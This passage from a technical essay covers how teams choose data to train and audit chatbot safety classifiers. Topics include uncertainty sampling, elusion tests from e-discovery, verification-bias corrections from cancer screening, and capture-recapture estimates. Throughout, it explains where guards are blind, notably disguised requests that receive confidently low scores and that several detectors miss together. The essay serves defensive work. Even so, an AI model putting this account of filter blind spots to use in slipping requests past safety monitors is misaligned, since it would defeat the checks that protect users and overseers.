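The pool held about 134,000 examples. Language models had written about 120,000 of them, and the rest came from a public dataset of conversations. The team reduced these to 15,000 in four steps:

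1. BERT converted each example into a list of numbers, placing similar texts close together.
2. A clustering algorithm grouped neighbouring examples.
3. Gemma 1, a chat model, estimated the probability *p* that each example broke any of the policies. The team took the examples with the smallest margin, $|p - 0.5|$, and kept 10% of the high-margin examples "in case of wrong predictions in high-confidence examples".
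4. The team went round the clusters in turn, taking examples from each until it had enough.

Three people then labelled each example, and the majority decided. The team used 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing.

The last step stops one large cluster from filling the batch, but it can only choose among examples that survived the third step. If Gemma 1 confidently scored every example of a disguise as safe, that disguise reached the clusters only through the 10% reserve. Picking from each cluster in turn before looking at the scores would protect such examples better, though annotators would read more prompts that taught the model little.

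The test examples went through the same selection, so they also contain few confident misses. A guard could do well on them and still have the blind spot that the reserve was meant to cover.

### Where a score of 0.02 comes in the queue

The invented pool from the opening section shows how much a reserve like this can find. It has 10,000 prompts, and this time their scores fall into three groups:

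- 700 blunt requests score 0.95.
- 200 borderline requests, 10 disguised ones and 90 harmless prompts score between 0.3 and 0.7.
- 90 disguised requests and 8,910 harmless prompts score 0.02.

The team can afford 300 labels. The table gives the expected number of each kind of prompt under five ways of choosing them.

| How the team chooses 300 prompts | Blunt | Borderline | Disguised, middle score | Disguised, scored 0.02 | Harmless |
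|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 270 |
| Highest scores | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closest to 0.5 | 0 | 200 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| A third each way | 107 | 69 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 120 |
| 270 closest to 0.5, 30 random from the rest | 2 | 180 | 9 | 0.3 | 109 |

Uncertainty sampling finds every borderline request but none of the ninety disguised ones that score 0.02. If the scores stayed the same, a second batch wouldn't find them either. A score of 0.95 is 0.45 from the midpoint of 0.5, and a score of 0.02 is 0.48 from it, so all 700 blunt requests come before the disguised ones in the queue. The team would have to label 1,000 prompts before reaching the low-scoring ones, and only 1% of the low-scoring prompts are disguised requests.

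The scores change because the team retrains the classifier after each batch. Training on the ten disguised requests that scored in the middle might raise the scores of the other ninety. But a team shouldn't rely on this, since after ten rounds of uncertainty sampling, Silcock and Löwe's model still missed nearly all the hate against groups absent from its starting set.

In this example, random sampling finds more low-scoring disguised requests than the other methods, but still fewer than three per batch. OpenAI's mixture would find about one per batch if it gave each stream a third of the samples, and reserving 10% of each batch for random samples would find one every three or four batches. Over many rounds, either is much better than using no random samples, but neither would fix a blind spot quickly.

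### Labelling only the middle

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, selected prompts by uncertainty alone. They wanted to train guards to identify a user's intent before judging the request, so they needed prompts whose wording is a poor guide to that intent.

Ferrao and colleagues started from WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. They trained three copies of a small classifier on a tenth of its English training prompts, averaged the three scores for each remaining prompt, and sent annotators only prompts with an average between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students wrote a sentence describing the intent behind each prompt and rated how harmful it was. Removing unusable items left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

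Despite the small dataset, their best guard averaged an F1 of 83.6% on five outside benchmarks, compared with 80.9% for the best existing guard tested and 81.5% for GPT-5.4. The guard is an 8-billion-parameter model that they rewarded for both the right label and a faithful description of intent.

It is tempting to credit the selection, but one of their side experiments suggests otherwise. They trained Gemma-3-12B on the same prompts with three kinds of label:

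| Training data, same prompts throughout | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No training | 80.2% |
| Original WildGuardMix labels | 80.0% |
| New human labels | 81.1% |
| New human labels and intents | 82.2% |

Training on the uncertain prompts with their old labels did not improve the model. All of the gain came from the students' new labels, which reversed 27.5% of the unreliable old ones. Label errors also become concentrated when only a classifier's misses are kept. A team that selects uncertain prompts should therefore plan to relabel them.

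Even the new labels are open to dispute, since students who labelled the same prompt agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ferrao and colleagues also divided the uncertain range of scores into six equal bands and gave each student one band, so a strict student would make that band look more harmful than its neighbours.

Of the prompts that uncertainty sampling selected, 70.1% were labelled "adversarial" in the original dataset, meaning that they used jailbreak-style wording, though some were harmless. Uncertainty sampling therefore finds more than borderline requests. The classifiers had trained on many jailbreak-style prompts and were often unsure about them. A score as low as 0.02 is more likely when a classifier has never seen a particular kind of disguise. Uncertainty sampling can therefore improve a guard's handling of disguises that it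 partly recognises, but it offers little help with new ones.

The remaining errors fit that explanation, although they don't prove it. After basic training on the new data, a guard made 205 errors on WildGuard's test set, and 69% of them were harmful prompts that it classified as safe. In these cases, the guard often described the cover story as the user's real aim. About 30% of the errors on three test sets persisted under all three of the more advanced training methods that Ferrao and colleagues examined, and many of these errors involved prompts with adversarial framing.

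In the same comparison, the largest ShieldGemma model had the highest F1 of any system on OpenAI's moderation benchmark (81.4%) and the lowest on WildGuard's test (51.2%). One would expect this pattern if Cluster-Margin had left out confident misses. But ShieldGemma's policies cover fewer kinds of harm than WildGuard's test does, which could easily account for most of the gap.

A more extreme claim for labelling the middle comes from Google's work on unsafe advertisements. A summary by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, reports that Google replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert labels, collected in five or six rounds near the model's decision boundary, and that a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts rose by 55 to 65%. The number of labels fell a few hundredfold; the 10,000 in the title refers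 to the best case in production. The project changed the labellers as well as the selection, and judged both models by how well they matched experts, so careful labelling may explain much of the improvement here too.

### One-sided feedback

The blind spot sustains itself if a team labels only what its classifier flags. Learning theorists call this "apple tasting". The learner accepts (here, flags) or rejects each item and sees the correct answer only for the items it accepts, just as a taster finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it.

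When people review only the prompts a guard flags, they can correct its false positives but not its false negatives. Suppose the guard gives one style of harmless prompt a score of 0.98. It flags these prompts, people review them, and the new labels correct the error in training. If it gives a style of harmful prompt a score of 0.02, nobody reviews those prompts, so the error stays. The team can repeat this loop many times and collect thousands of labels without getting any for that style. User complaints have the same bias, since people complain about refusals they didn't deserve but have no reason to report harmful answers they wanted.

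Existing filters can also hide offensive examples from a new classifier. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, built a classifier at Google for advertisements that become offensive next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "night out" dress beside a search for a child's graduation dress. They trained it on both ads that users had seen and ads that existing filters had rejected. Training only on the ads shown, they write, "would blind the model to offensive examples currently being caught". A chatbot team has the same problem if it trains a classifier only on conversations that its guard let through.

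The remedy for one-sided feedback is exploration, which means labelling some prompts at random even though the classifier rates them safe. If a share *p* of the low-scoring prompts is harmful, the chance of finding at least one in *m* random labels is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

Random exploration can find common blind spots with little labeling, but rare ones take far more. In the invented pool, *p* is 1%, and 300 labels give a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful low scorer. If only one low scorer in 10,000 were harmful, the same chance would take about 30,000 labels. Ferrao and colleagues' students spent a median of 57 seconds on each prompt, including the sentence about intent. At that pace, 300 labels take about five hours and 30,000 take about 475.

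But a team may need only the first example, because it can then search for others like it. Kumar and colleagues built a network linking ads with similar images and landing pages, then spread the label "offensive" through it from a small set that people had labelled. This found ads that resembled known offensive ones but had different text. They used the enlarged set to choose borderline cases, and had people label several thousand of them to train a large model. That model labelled millions more for the small model that runs in production.

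In a live test, the new system served over 80% fewer offensive combinations than the old one at the same false positive rate. A separate Gemini model judged the combinations, and the larger model used for the training labels was also a Gemini model, so the two could have made some of the same errors. Kumar and colleagues used different architectures for them to reduce that risk. The test measured the whole system, so the search through similar ads accounts for only part of the improvement.

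The same idea should work for prompts if the search uses something that the disguise doesn't change. Comparing words would fail for many disguised requests, but comparing the answers they produce might work better, since a disguise mostly hides the request, not the answer.

Labeling a random sample of low-scoring items also lets a team estimate how much it has missed. Random sampling gives some protection against tampering too, because selection rules can be manipulated, as Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed for image classifiers in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*.

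### Disagreement and diversity

A team can also select prompts on which several models disagree. This is close to uncertainty sampling, but it can find prompts that an average score would hide. If three classifiers give a prompt scores of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.90, the average is 0.31. Ferrao and colleagues' rule would have skipped that prompt, although one classifier rated it almost certainly harmful. Selecting by disagreement would put it near the front of the queue.

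This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Three models with the same architecture and training data will tend to miss the same disguises, as the 25 hate speech classifiers may have done in pooling. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining different kinds of classifier works better. On jailbreak attempts by human testers, the scores of a probe that reads Claude's activations correlated less with a separate language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. This was true even though the probe had learned from another classifier's scores. Combining the probe with the separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

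Karne gained little by pairing guards, mostly because the pair had to share a 1% limit on false positives. That limit matters much less in active learning, where a false alarm takes a minute of an annotator's time and doesn't wrongly refuse a user. Combining guards could therefore help in choosing what to label even if it helps little in production. But the combination would still miss any request that every guard scores as safe.

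Diversity sampling spreads the labels over different regions of the pool, usually by clustering the prompts and taking some from each cluster, so it can select prompts that no model has flagged. Markov and colleagues didn't try it because of the computation it required, which is a smaller obstacle today. The method's success depends on how the clusters form. When users copy a jailbreak template, the copies probably form their own cluster, and labeling a few of them will expose the template. But a disguised request that reads like an ordinary question about cooking will be grouped with thousands of real cooking questions, and taking two or three prompts from that cluster is little better than a random draw.

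### Writing the examples from a policy

All of these methods search for harmful prompts that already exist. A team can instead generate its own examples, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that a classifier should block and the kinds it should allow. A version of Claude without safety training wrote requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They also translated and paraphrased the examples or applied known jailbreak techniques to them.

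Each example gets its label from the instruction used to generate it. If the model was told to write a request about acquiring restricted chemicals, the request is labelled harmful and keeps that label after a jailbreak technique disguises it. The example can therefore enter the training set even if no classifier recognises the disguise. Karne's reworded training pairs work on the same principle.

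In automated tests about chemical weapons, Claude blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts on its own and 95% with the classifiers. The tests included kinds of rewording that were not in the training data. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Performance improved with more training examples and, in general, with more ways of rewording them. Including examples written from the harmless half of the constitution improved robustness by over 40%.

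Markov and colleagues had tried labelling by instruction a few years earlier, with the opposite result. They had GPT-3 write twice as many examples as their labelled training set contained, took each label from the instruction, and found that the additions made the model worse. They suspected that wrong labels were to blame, since they already had a large set of good ones. More careful synthetic data did help them. Adding 69,000 curated examples, many of which paired a negative description with either a group of people or an object, raised average precision on hate from 0.417 to 0.551. (One of their templates for self-harm also told GPT-3 to avoid the term "self-harm", an early attempt to reduce explicitness.)

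ShieldGemma's data suggests how often a language model can fail when told to write adversarial content. Most of the pool came from such instructions, yet people labelled 59% of the test examples benign. The failure rate across the whole pool would be lower than 59%, because some of the answers were benign on purpose and Cluster-Margin had favoured uncertain examples. Still, ShieldGemma's team was wise to have people decide the labels.

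### The filters that remain

Sharma and colleagues didn't have people label every example, so they needed automatic checks. Several of these are filters of the kind this method seems to avoid. They didn't measure the values in the last column of the table, which follow from how each check works.

| What the team removed or advised removing | Reason | What might be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and off-topic text | The example would have the wrong label | Topics that the writing model refuses most often |
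| Machine-made attacks that drew no harmful answer | They weren't working attacks | Attacks whose harm the grading model missed |
| Machine-made attacks whose answers differed too much from a direct answer to the original question | They added noise and caused wrongful refusals | Attacks that obtain the same information in an unusual form |
| "Benign" questions too close to the harmful categories | Their labels were unreliable | Harmless borderline requests |

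The two checks on attacks resemble WildTeaming's low-risk pruner, with the important improvement that they are based on the answer an attack produces instead of the wording of the prompt. The likely losses are also small, because machine-made attacks and the harmless questions used to balance them generally made up less than 2% of the training data. Most of the disguised examples came from rewording ordinary ones.

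The advice about benign questions is almost the reverse of uncertainty sampling. Active learning seeks out prompts near the boundary because a person can decide how to label them, but an instruction can't, so Sharma and colleagues had good reason to leave them out. For the chemical weapons classifiers, they also dropped the machine-made attacks and the matching benign questions. Leaving out borderline prompts could lead to more false positives on difficult but legitimate questions. Those classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which is much more technical. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' limited ability, and larger classifiers did have fewer false positives. Having people label a few hundred such questions would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the missing borderline examples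 also contributed.

Examples written from a policy also leave gaps, because they are limited to what people put in the policy and what the model generates from it. The team can fill these gaps by revising the policy in response to the classifier's mistakes, which is a form of active learning applied to rules instead of prompts. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by adding harmless categories that the previous classifier had tended to refuse. Missed attacks are harder to correct this way because someone has to notice them first.

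Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained their 2026 guards on the same kind of synthetic data. The final version refused 0.05% of real traffic, and testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against it. Design changes probably explain much of the improvement over the 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that adding data more representative of real traffic could improve the guards further. Active learning would be one way to choose that data.

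## Auditing the discarded prompts

A team can learn what its filter removed by reading a random sample of the discards, which takes a day or two and no new tools. But the results are easy to misread because harmful prompts are rare among the discards, so a handful in the sample can represent hundreds in the pool. Lawyers and cancer researchers have faced this problem for decades, and a safety team could easily repeat some of their mistakes.

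### Elusion tests in lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. Companies hold too many emails for anyone to read them all, so lawyers use keywords or a trained classifier to choose which ones people will review. The rest go into the "null set", which is equivalent to the discarded prompts. In an elusion test, people review a random sample from the null set.

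Lawyers have good reason to audit the documents a search leaves out. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched files about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, they could not have detected the shortfall from the results alone.

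Grossman and Cormack offer a model protocol, adapted from a 2018 court order in an antitrust case about broiler chickens. It combines random samples from up to four groups:

- 400 documents that the review marked relevant
- 400 that a person read and marked irrelevant
- 1,600 that the classifier excluded
- 1,600 that keywords excluded, if the lawyers used keywords

An expert on the case then labels all of them in random order, without seeing each document's classifier score, earlier labels or group. If none of the 1,600 documents sampled from those the classifier excluded is relevant, the lawyers can be 95% confident that at most 0.23% of all the excluded documents are relevant.

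The elusion rate means little alone, so the protocol includes documents that the search found. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing still has an elusion rate of only 1%. Lawyers have to convert the rate into a number of missed documents and compare it with the number found.

A low elusion rate can still leave many relevant documents in a large null set, as in Deal Genius v. O2COOL, a patent case from 2023. Favro, the court's special master, had to decide in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* whether Deal Genius should search its emails further. The company had sampled 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. By the time of the order, the null set had grown to 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that it held about 530 relevant ones. The exact 95% interval for that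 number runs from about 67 to 2,000. Even the lower end exceeds the 54 documents that Deal Genius had produced in that round.

O2COOL then proposed another search, combining words for the product with two surnames. It returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review all 50 documents that a further search had returned. The order was sensible, but the test hadn't failed. A sample of that size had only about an 11% chance of including any of the 28 documents, and 28 is well within an estimate of several hundred remaining relevant documents. Random sampling can estimate how many relevant documents remain, but someone who knows what to look for has to search for them.

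Favro also pointed out that the null set probably contained many emails from outside the relevant dates, since Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes. Such emails lower the elusion rate without reducing the number of missed documents. A safety team that added a million ordinary chats to its pool would get the same misleading drop.

The sample size of 2,397 comes from a convention. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on 2,399, which gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Courts have adopted the convention too, and e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports an order that required about 2,400 documents for this reason. But that margin applies to a rate near 50% and is no use for a rate of 0.08%, and Grossman and Cormack advise calculating the interval after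 the review, from the number of relevant documents in the sample.

### Biopsies for men with low readings

Prostate cancer screening uses a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). For years, doctors recommended biopsies mainly to men with high readings, often above 4 nanograms per millilitre, so researchers knew little about how many men with lower readings had cancer. If they calculated the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from the men who had biopsies, they overstated it. This error, called verification bias, arose because most of the cancers the test missed were in men who had no biopsy.

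The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial offered men biopsies after seven years, regardless of their PSA readings. In the placebo group, 2,950 men had a biopsy despite never having had a reading above 4.0 or an abnormal physical examination. Doctors found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2%.

| PSA reading | Share of men with cancer |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 6.6% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 10.1% |
| 1.1 to 2.0 | 17.0% |
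| 2.1 to 3.0 | 23.9% |
| 3.1 to 4.0 | 26.9% |

Men with lower PSA readings had cancer less often, but some men in every range had it. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) used the same trial to estimate that a cutoff of 4.1 detects only 20.5% of cancers, with a false positive rate of 6.2%.

That may be less serious than it sounds, because only 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade, and the test was better at separating high-grade cancers from other cases than at separating cancer from no cancer. Reviewers auditing prompts should likewise record how harmful each missed prompt is, because missing 200 mildly harmful prompts is a different problem from missing 200 seriously harmful ones.

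Punglia and colleagues had tried to correct the bias statistically in 2003, before these results were available. They had PSA readings for 6,691 men, 11% of whom had undergone a biopsy. According to *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* (Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman, 2013), the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity of a 4.1 cutoff for men under 60 from about 43% to 18%, and the false positive rate from 22% to 2%. The corrected sensitivity is close to the trial's 20.5%, although the trial's men were 55 or older.

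Another corrected figure held up less well. Correction raised Punglia and colleagues' estimate of AUROC from 0.69 to 0.86, but the prevention trial later found about 0.70 for men under 70. The difference in ages might explain some of the gap. Cronin and Vickers (2008) offer a simpler explanation in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. The data apparently contained no confirmed cancer in a man under 60 with a reading below 0.9. By their estimate, one such cancer would have reduced the corrected figure from 0.86 to 0.78.

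### The Begg-Greenes correction

The usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales up what reviewers found in each group to the size of that group. Suppose the filter flags $n_1$ prompts and leaves $n_0$ unflagged. People check $v_1$ of the flagged prompts and find $h_1$ harmful ones, and they check $v_0$ of the unflagged prompts and find $h_0$. The corrected recall is

$$\hat R = \frac{n_1\,h_1/v_1}{n_1\,h_1/v_1 + n_0\,h_0/v_0}$$

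Cronin and Vickers work through an example of a screening programme with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway and 5 have cancer. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to each full group gives about 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

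This correction is imprecise when reviewers find few misses. In the same example, the estimated sensitivity would have been 77% with two cancers among the 40 normal scans, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected AUROC was about as precise as one from a study of 100 people who all had the test.

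The formula also assumes that, within each group, the choice of whom to check had nothing to do with who had cancer. This assumption fails when doctors order biopsies because something else worries them, or when moderators read the discarded prompts that users complained about. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* gives a version that adjusts for other information behind the choice, but it works only if someone recorded that information. Drawing the sample at random removes the problem. Grossman and Cormack's recall estimate is essentially the same calculation, applied to random samples.

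Verification bias is sometimes small. It disappears if reviewers check flagged and unflagged cases at the same rate, as Bradley and colleagues point out, or if both groups contain the same share of true cases. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a study of several prostate screening tests, the correction raised specificity but left sensitivity much the same. A team running a filter can't assume the bias will be small, because it usually reads most of the kept prompts and few of the discarded ones.

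### An audit in five steps

Both fields point to much the same procedure for prompts:

1. As the filter runs, log each discard with its score, the threshold and the filter's version. If several filters run in a row, record which one removed the prompt.
2. Draw a random sample from the log before anyone has looked through it.
3. Mix in some kept prompts, shuffle everything, and have people label it under the written policy without seeing the scores or which prompts the filter kept. For each harmful prompt, they also record the type and severity.
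4. Calculate the elusion rate, the number of missed prompts and the recall, each with an interval, for all harmful prompts and for each type.
5. Add the missed prompts to the training data with correct labels, and search the discards for others like them.

Recording which filter discarded each prompt matters because losses multiply across filters. If a keyword search, a classifier and an automatic label check each keep 85% of the harmful prompts that reach them, the pipeline keeps only 61%. A team that audits only the classifier will report 85%. Hiding the scores from labelers matters because, as Grossman and Cormack note, people label differently when they know which group an item came from.

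The hypothetical pool from the opening section has 9,135 discarded prompts, of which 225 are harmful. A random sample of 500 should contain about 12 harmful prompts, 5 of them disguised. Suppose the sample contains exactly 12 and 5, and people have already labelled all 865 kept prompts.

| | Found in the sample | Estimated number discarded (95% interval) | Kept | Estimated recall (95% interval) |
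|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | 12 | 219 (114 to 380) | 775 | 78% (67 to 87%) |
| Disguised | 5 | 91 (30 to 212) | 10 | 10% (5 to 25%) |

The intervals are wide, but even at the favourable end of the one in the bottom row, the filter caught only a quarter of the disguised requests. The team would have learned this from 500 labels, or about eight hours of work at the pace of Ferrao and colleagues' students. The reviewers need to record types because the problem isn't visible in the top row's 78%.

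If people have labelled only a sample of the kept prompts, the sampling adds a second source of error, and the interval has to allow for both. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares ways of doing this.

Suppose instead that the 500 discards contain nothing harmful. The upper 95% bound on the elusion rate is the value of *p* that solves

$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05$$

which is about 0.6%, or 55 prompts. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size. (This bound is one-sided. Grossman and Cormack's 0.23% comes from the stricter two-sided interval, which would give 0.74% here, or 67 prompts.)

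A sample of discards with no misses suggests that the filter works well overall, but it may be weak evidence about rare types. If the kept set held ten disguised requests and the discards held 55 more, the filter would have caught only 15% of them, and the sample could still have included none of the 55. The ToxicChat team's single miss among 48 toxic prompts left even more uncertainty.

### Spreading the labels across scores

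Most discarded prompts are harmless and score very low, so they make up most of a simple random sample. A stratified audit divides the discarded prompts into bands by score, samples each band at its own rate, and weights each label by the inverse of the prompt's probability of selection.

Suppose 735 of the invented discards score above 0.1, including all 35 blunt and all 100 borderline ones, and the other 8,400, including the 90 disguised ones, score below 0.1. The table compares four ways of dividing 500 labels. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated number of harmful discards and the true number, 225.

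| Labels above 0.1 / below 0.1 | Harmful prompts found, on average | Disguised prompts found, on average | Standard error | Chance of finding no disguised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 460 (simple random) | 12 | 4.9 | 63 | 0.7% |
| 124 / 376 | 27 | 4.0 | 51 | 2% |
| 400 / 100 | 75 | 1.1 | 88 | 34% |
| 500 / 0 | 92 | 0 | no valid estimate | 100% |

The split in the second row is best for estimating the total. Each labeled prompt above 0.1 then represents about 6 prompts, and each one below represents about 22. With this split, 330 labels would give as precise an estimate as 500 drawn at random.

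The estimate is worse in the third row, even though people find six times as many harmful prompts as with simple random sampling. Each labeled prompt in the low band represents 84 prompts, so finding one more or one fewer disguised request changes the estimated total by 84. About a third of the time, the team would find none and conclude that its filter misses no disguised requests.

Stratifying by score doesn't help count the disguised requests. They are all in the low band, so labeling more prompts from other bands and fewer from this one only reduces the number found. A team worried mainly about confident misses may as well sample at random, or split the low band by something else, such as topic or length.

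Dobi and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation based on their Pinterest system, which uses continuous weighting instead of bands. Weighting items by risk score as well as by views raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights. They advise using the gentlest weighting that finds enough violations.

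They also tested what happens as a risk model becomes outdated. With a badly degraded score, the interval was 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. Even a poor filter can therefore safely guide its own audit, as long as every discarded prompt has a known and reasonable chance of being selected.

### Cheaper checks

Running a second classifier over the discarded prompts and reading whatever it flags takes little effort and finds real misses, each of which is useful for training. But the number it finds is only a lower bound on the total. Karne found that guards often miss the same softly worded requests, so a second guard that flags nothing is weak evidence that the discards contain no misses.

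A stronger general model makes a better judge, and a team can afford to run one on every discarded prompt. At the price Xin and colleagues reported for o3, just under one cent a prompt, judging all 9,135 discards would cost less than $100. If the judge flagged 80% of the harmful discards and 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag 269 prompts, 180 of them harmful. People could read all 269 and use the other 231 of their 500 labels on a random sample of the prompts it didn't flag.

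This brings the standard error down to about 41, lower than in any row of the table above, and the team recovers about 180 harmful prompts for training instead of 12. The random part still matters. If the 45 harmful prompts that the judge missed are all disguised, the team would expect to find only about one of them with the 231 labels, and would have a 31% chance of finding none.

An audit's result can depend on the choice of judge. Dobi and colleagues compared models and groups of reviewers with a single trained reviewer, treating policy experts' labels as correct. These are their results for one policy area, in percentage points.

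| Judge | Recall, compared with one reviewer | False positive rate, compared with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, majority vote | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus-4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Three model calls, majority vote | −5.0 | −2.7 |

If a team switched from Gemini to Claude between two audits, recall on content like this would fall by 18 points and the false positive rate by 6 points. The measured elusion rate would probably fall sharply even if the filter hadn't changed. Pinterest guards against this by testing each new model on a set of expert-labelled examples. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes that set and an automated sampling method for extending its coverage.

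Clustering helps reviewers find missed jailbreak templates, but they can estimate an elusion rate from it only if they sample at random within every cluster and weight the results. Targeted searches, like the one that found O2COOL's 28 documents, can also find missed examples but don't provide an elusion rate by themselves. Grossman and Cormack recommend searching the null set for as many varied examples as possible, because a review that leaves out a whole category of important documents is deficient whatever its recall.

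### Two detectors and the prompts that neither flags

Capture-recapture promises to estimate the misses without reading any unflagged prompts. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and tag some, release them, catch a second batch, and see how many carry tags. If the first catch has $n_1$ fish, the second has $n_2$, and $m$ fish are in both, the estimated population is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

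For prompts, two detectors replace the two catches, and people check the flagged prompts and count only the harmful ones. The formula works if a harmful prompt flagged by one detector is no more likely than any other harmful prompt to be flagged by the second. This condition fails because blunt prompts are easier than disguised ones for both detectors to flag.

Suppose a second detector runs on the invented pool with the same recall as the filter on each type. Suppose also that the two make unrelated mistakes within each type, which is a generous assumption.

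| Type | In the pool | Flagged by each detector | Flagged by both | Flagged by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 700 | 665 | 632 | 2 |
| Borderline | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Disguised | 100 | 10 | 1 | 81 |
| All harmful | 1,000 | 775 | 683 | 133 |

The formula gives 775 × 775 ÷ 683, or about 880 harmful prompts, but there are actually 1,000. By this estimate, the filter missed about 105 harmful prompts, when it actually missed 225. The estimate for harmful prompts that neither detector flagged is about 12, and the true number is 133.

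In this example, applying the formula to each type separately gives the right totals. But the estimate for disguised requests depends on the single prompt that both detectors flagged. If they had flagged two prompts in common, the estimate would be 50, and if they had flagged none in common, the formula would give no estimate.

With real detectors, the capture-recapture estimate probably falls even further short, because they also share blind spots within a type. The estimate can be too high if one detector specialises in what the other misses, but this is unlikely for two detectors trained on similar data. It is therefore best treated as a rough minimum, so a high estimate is a reason to worry but a low one is little reassurance. The estimate is more credible when the detectors work differently, for example when one reads the prompt and the other reads the answer.

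### When the labels are wrong

An audit can also go wrong because people mislabel prompts. With so few harmful prompts among the discards, even a careful labeller's false alarms can make up a large part of the count. If *θ* is the true elusion rate, *r* is the labeller's recall and *f* is the labeller's false positive rate, the measured rate is

$$\theta_{\text{measured}} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

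In the invented pool, the elusion rate *θ* is 2.46%. A labeller with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would report 3.19%, which implies 292 missed prompts instead of 225. That error is tolerable. But if a much better filter had discarded only 9 harmful prompts, the same labeller would report an elusion rate of about 1.09%, or 99 missed prompts, which is eleven times the true number.

Dobi and colleagues give a similar example from content moderation. When 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Low recall matters less for the total, because a labeller who misses a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth.

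If the team knows both error rates, it can reverse the calculation with what statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}$$

With the numbers above, (3.19 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) recovers the 2.46%. But *f* is hard to know. A team would estimate 275 missed prompts if it believed *f* was 0.5%, but 123 if it believed *f* was 2%. Measuring a rate that small takes hundreds of prompts known to be harmless. These should come from the same random sample as the audit, because a labeller's error rate may be quite different on textbook examples.

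For a single audit, it is easier to have experts recheck every prompt marked harmful. In a sample of 500, they would recheck about 16 prompts, including 5 false alarms. Pinterest does something similar when its measurements jump. Its team relabels the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to policy experts before accepting the change as real.

Rechecking the positives can't recover harmful prompts that labellers marked safe. At 90% recall, labellers would miss only about one harmful prompt in the sample of 500, but recall is probably lower on disguised requests, which can fool people too. If labellers caught only half of the disguised requests, the estimate of how many were discarded would be half the true number. Showing labellers a lightly safeguarded model's answers might help, as reading the answers did in WildTeaming's mining.

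Borderline prompts need different treatment, because often there is no error to correct. Grossman and Cormack report that two equally competent teams of reviewers agree on only about 70% of the documents that either team marks relevant. They therefore consider a measured recall of 70 to 80% consistent with a good review when an independent expert supplies the labels. Nearly half of the harmful discards in the invented pool are borderline, so a second team could easily change the total by dozens. The estimate for disguised requests should vary less between teams, if the reviewers understand the requests.

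### Measuring harm independently of the filter

A single audit describes one filter on one pool, but social media companies measure harm continuously. Facebook (2019) argued for measuring prevalence, or how often people see violating content, because a few items can reach a very large audience. Pinterest has measured prevalence every day for over a year and keeps the measurement separate from enforcement. Scores from the models that remove content help decide which items to sample, but they never serve as labels, and a low score doesn't exclude an item. A separate language model labels the sampled items, and its labels don't lead to action against posts or users.

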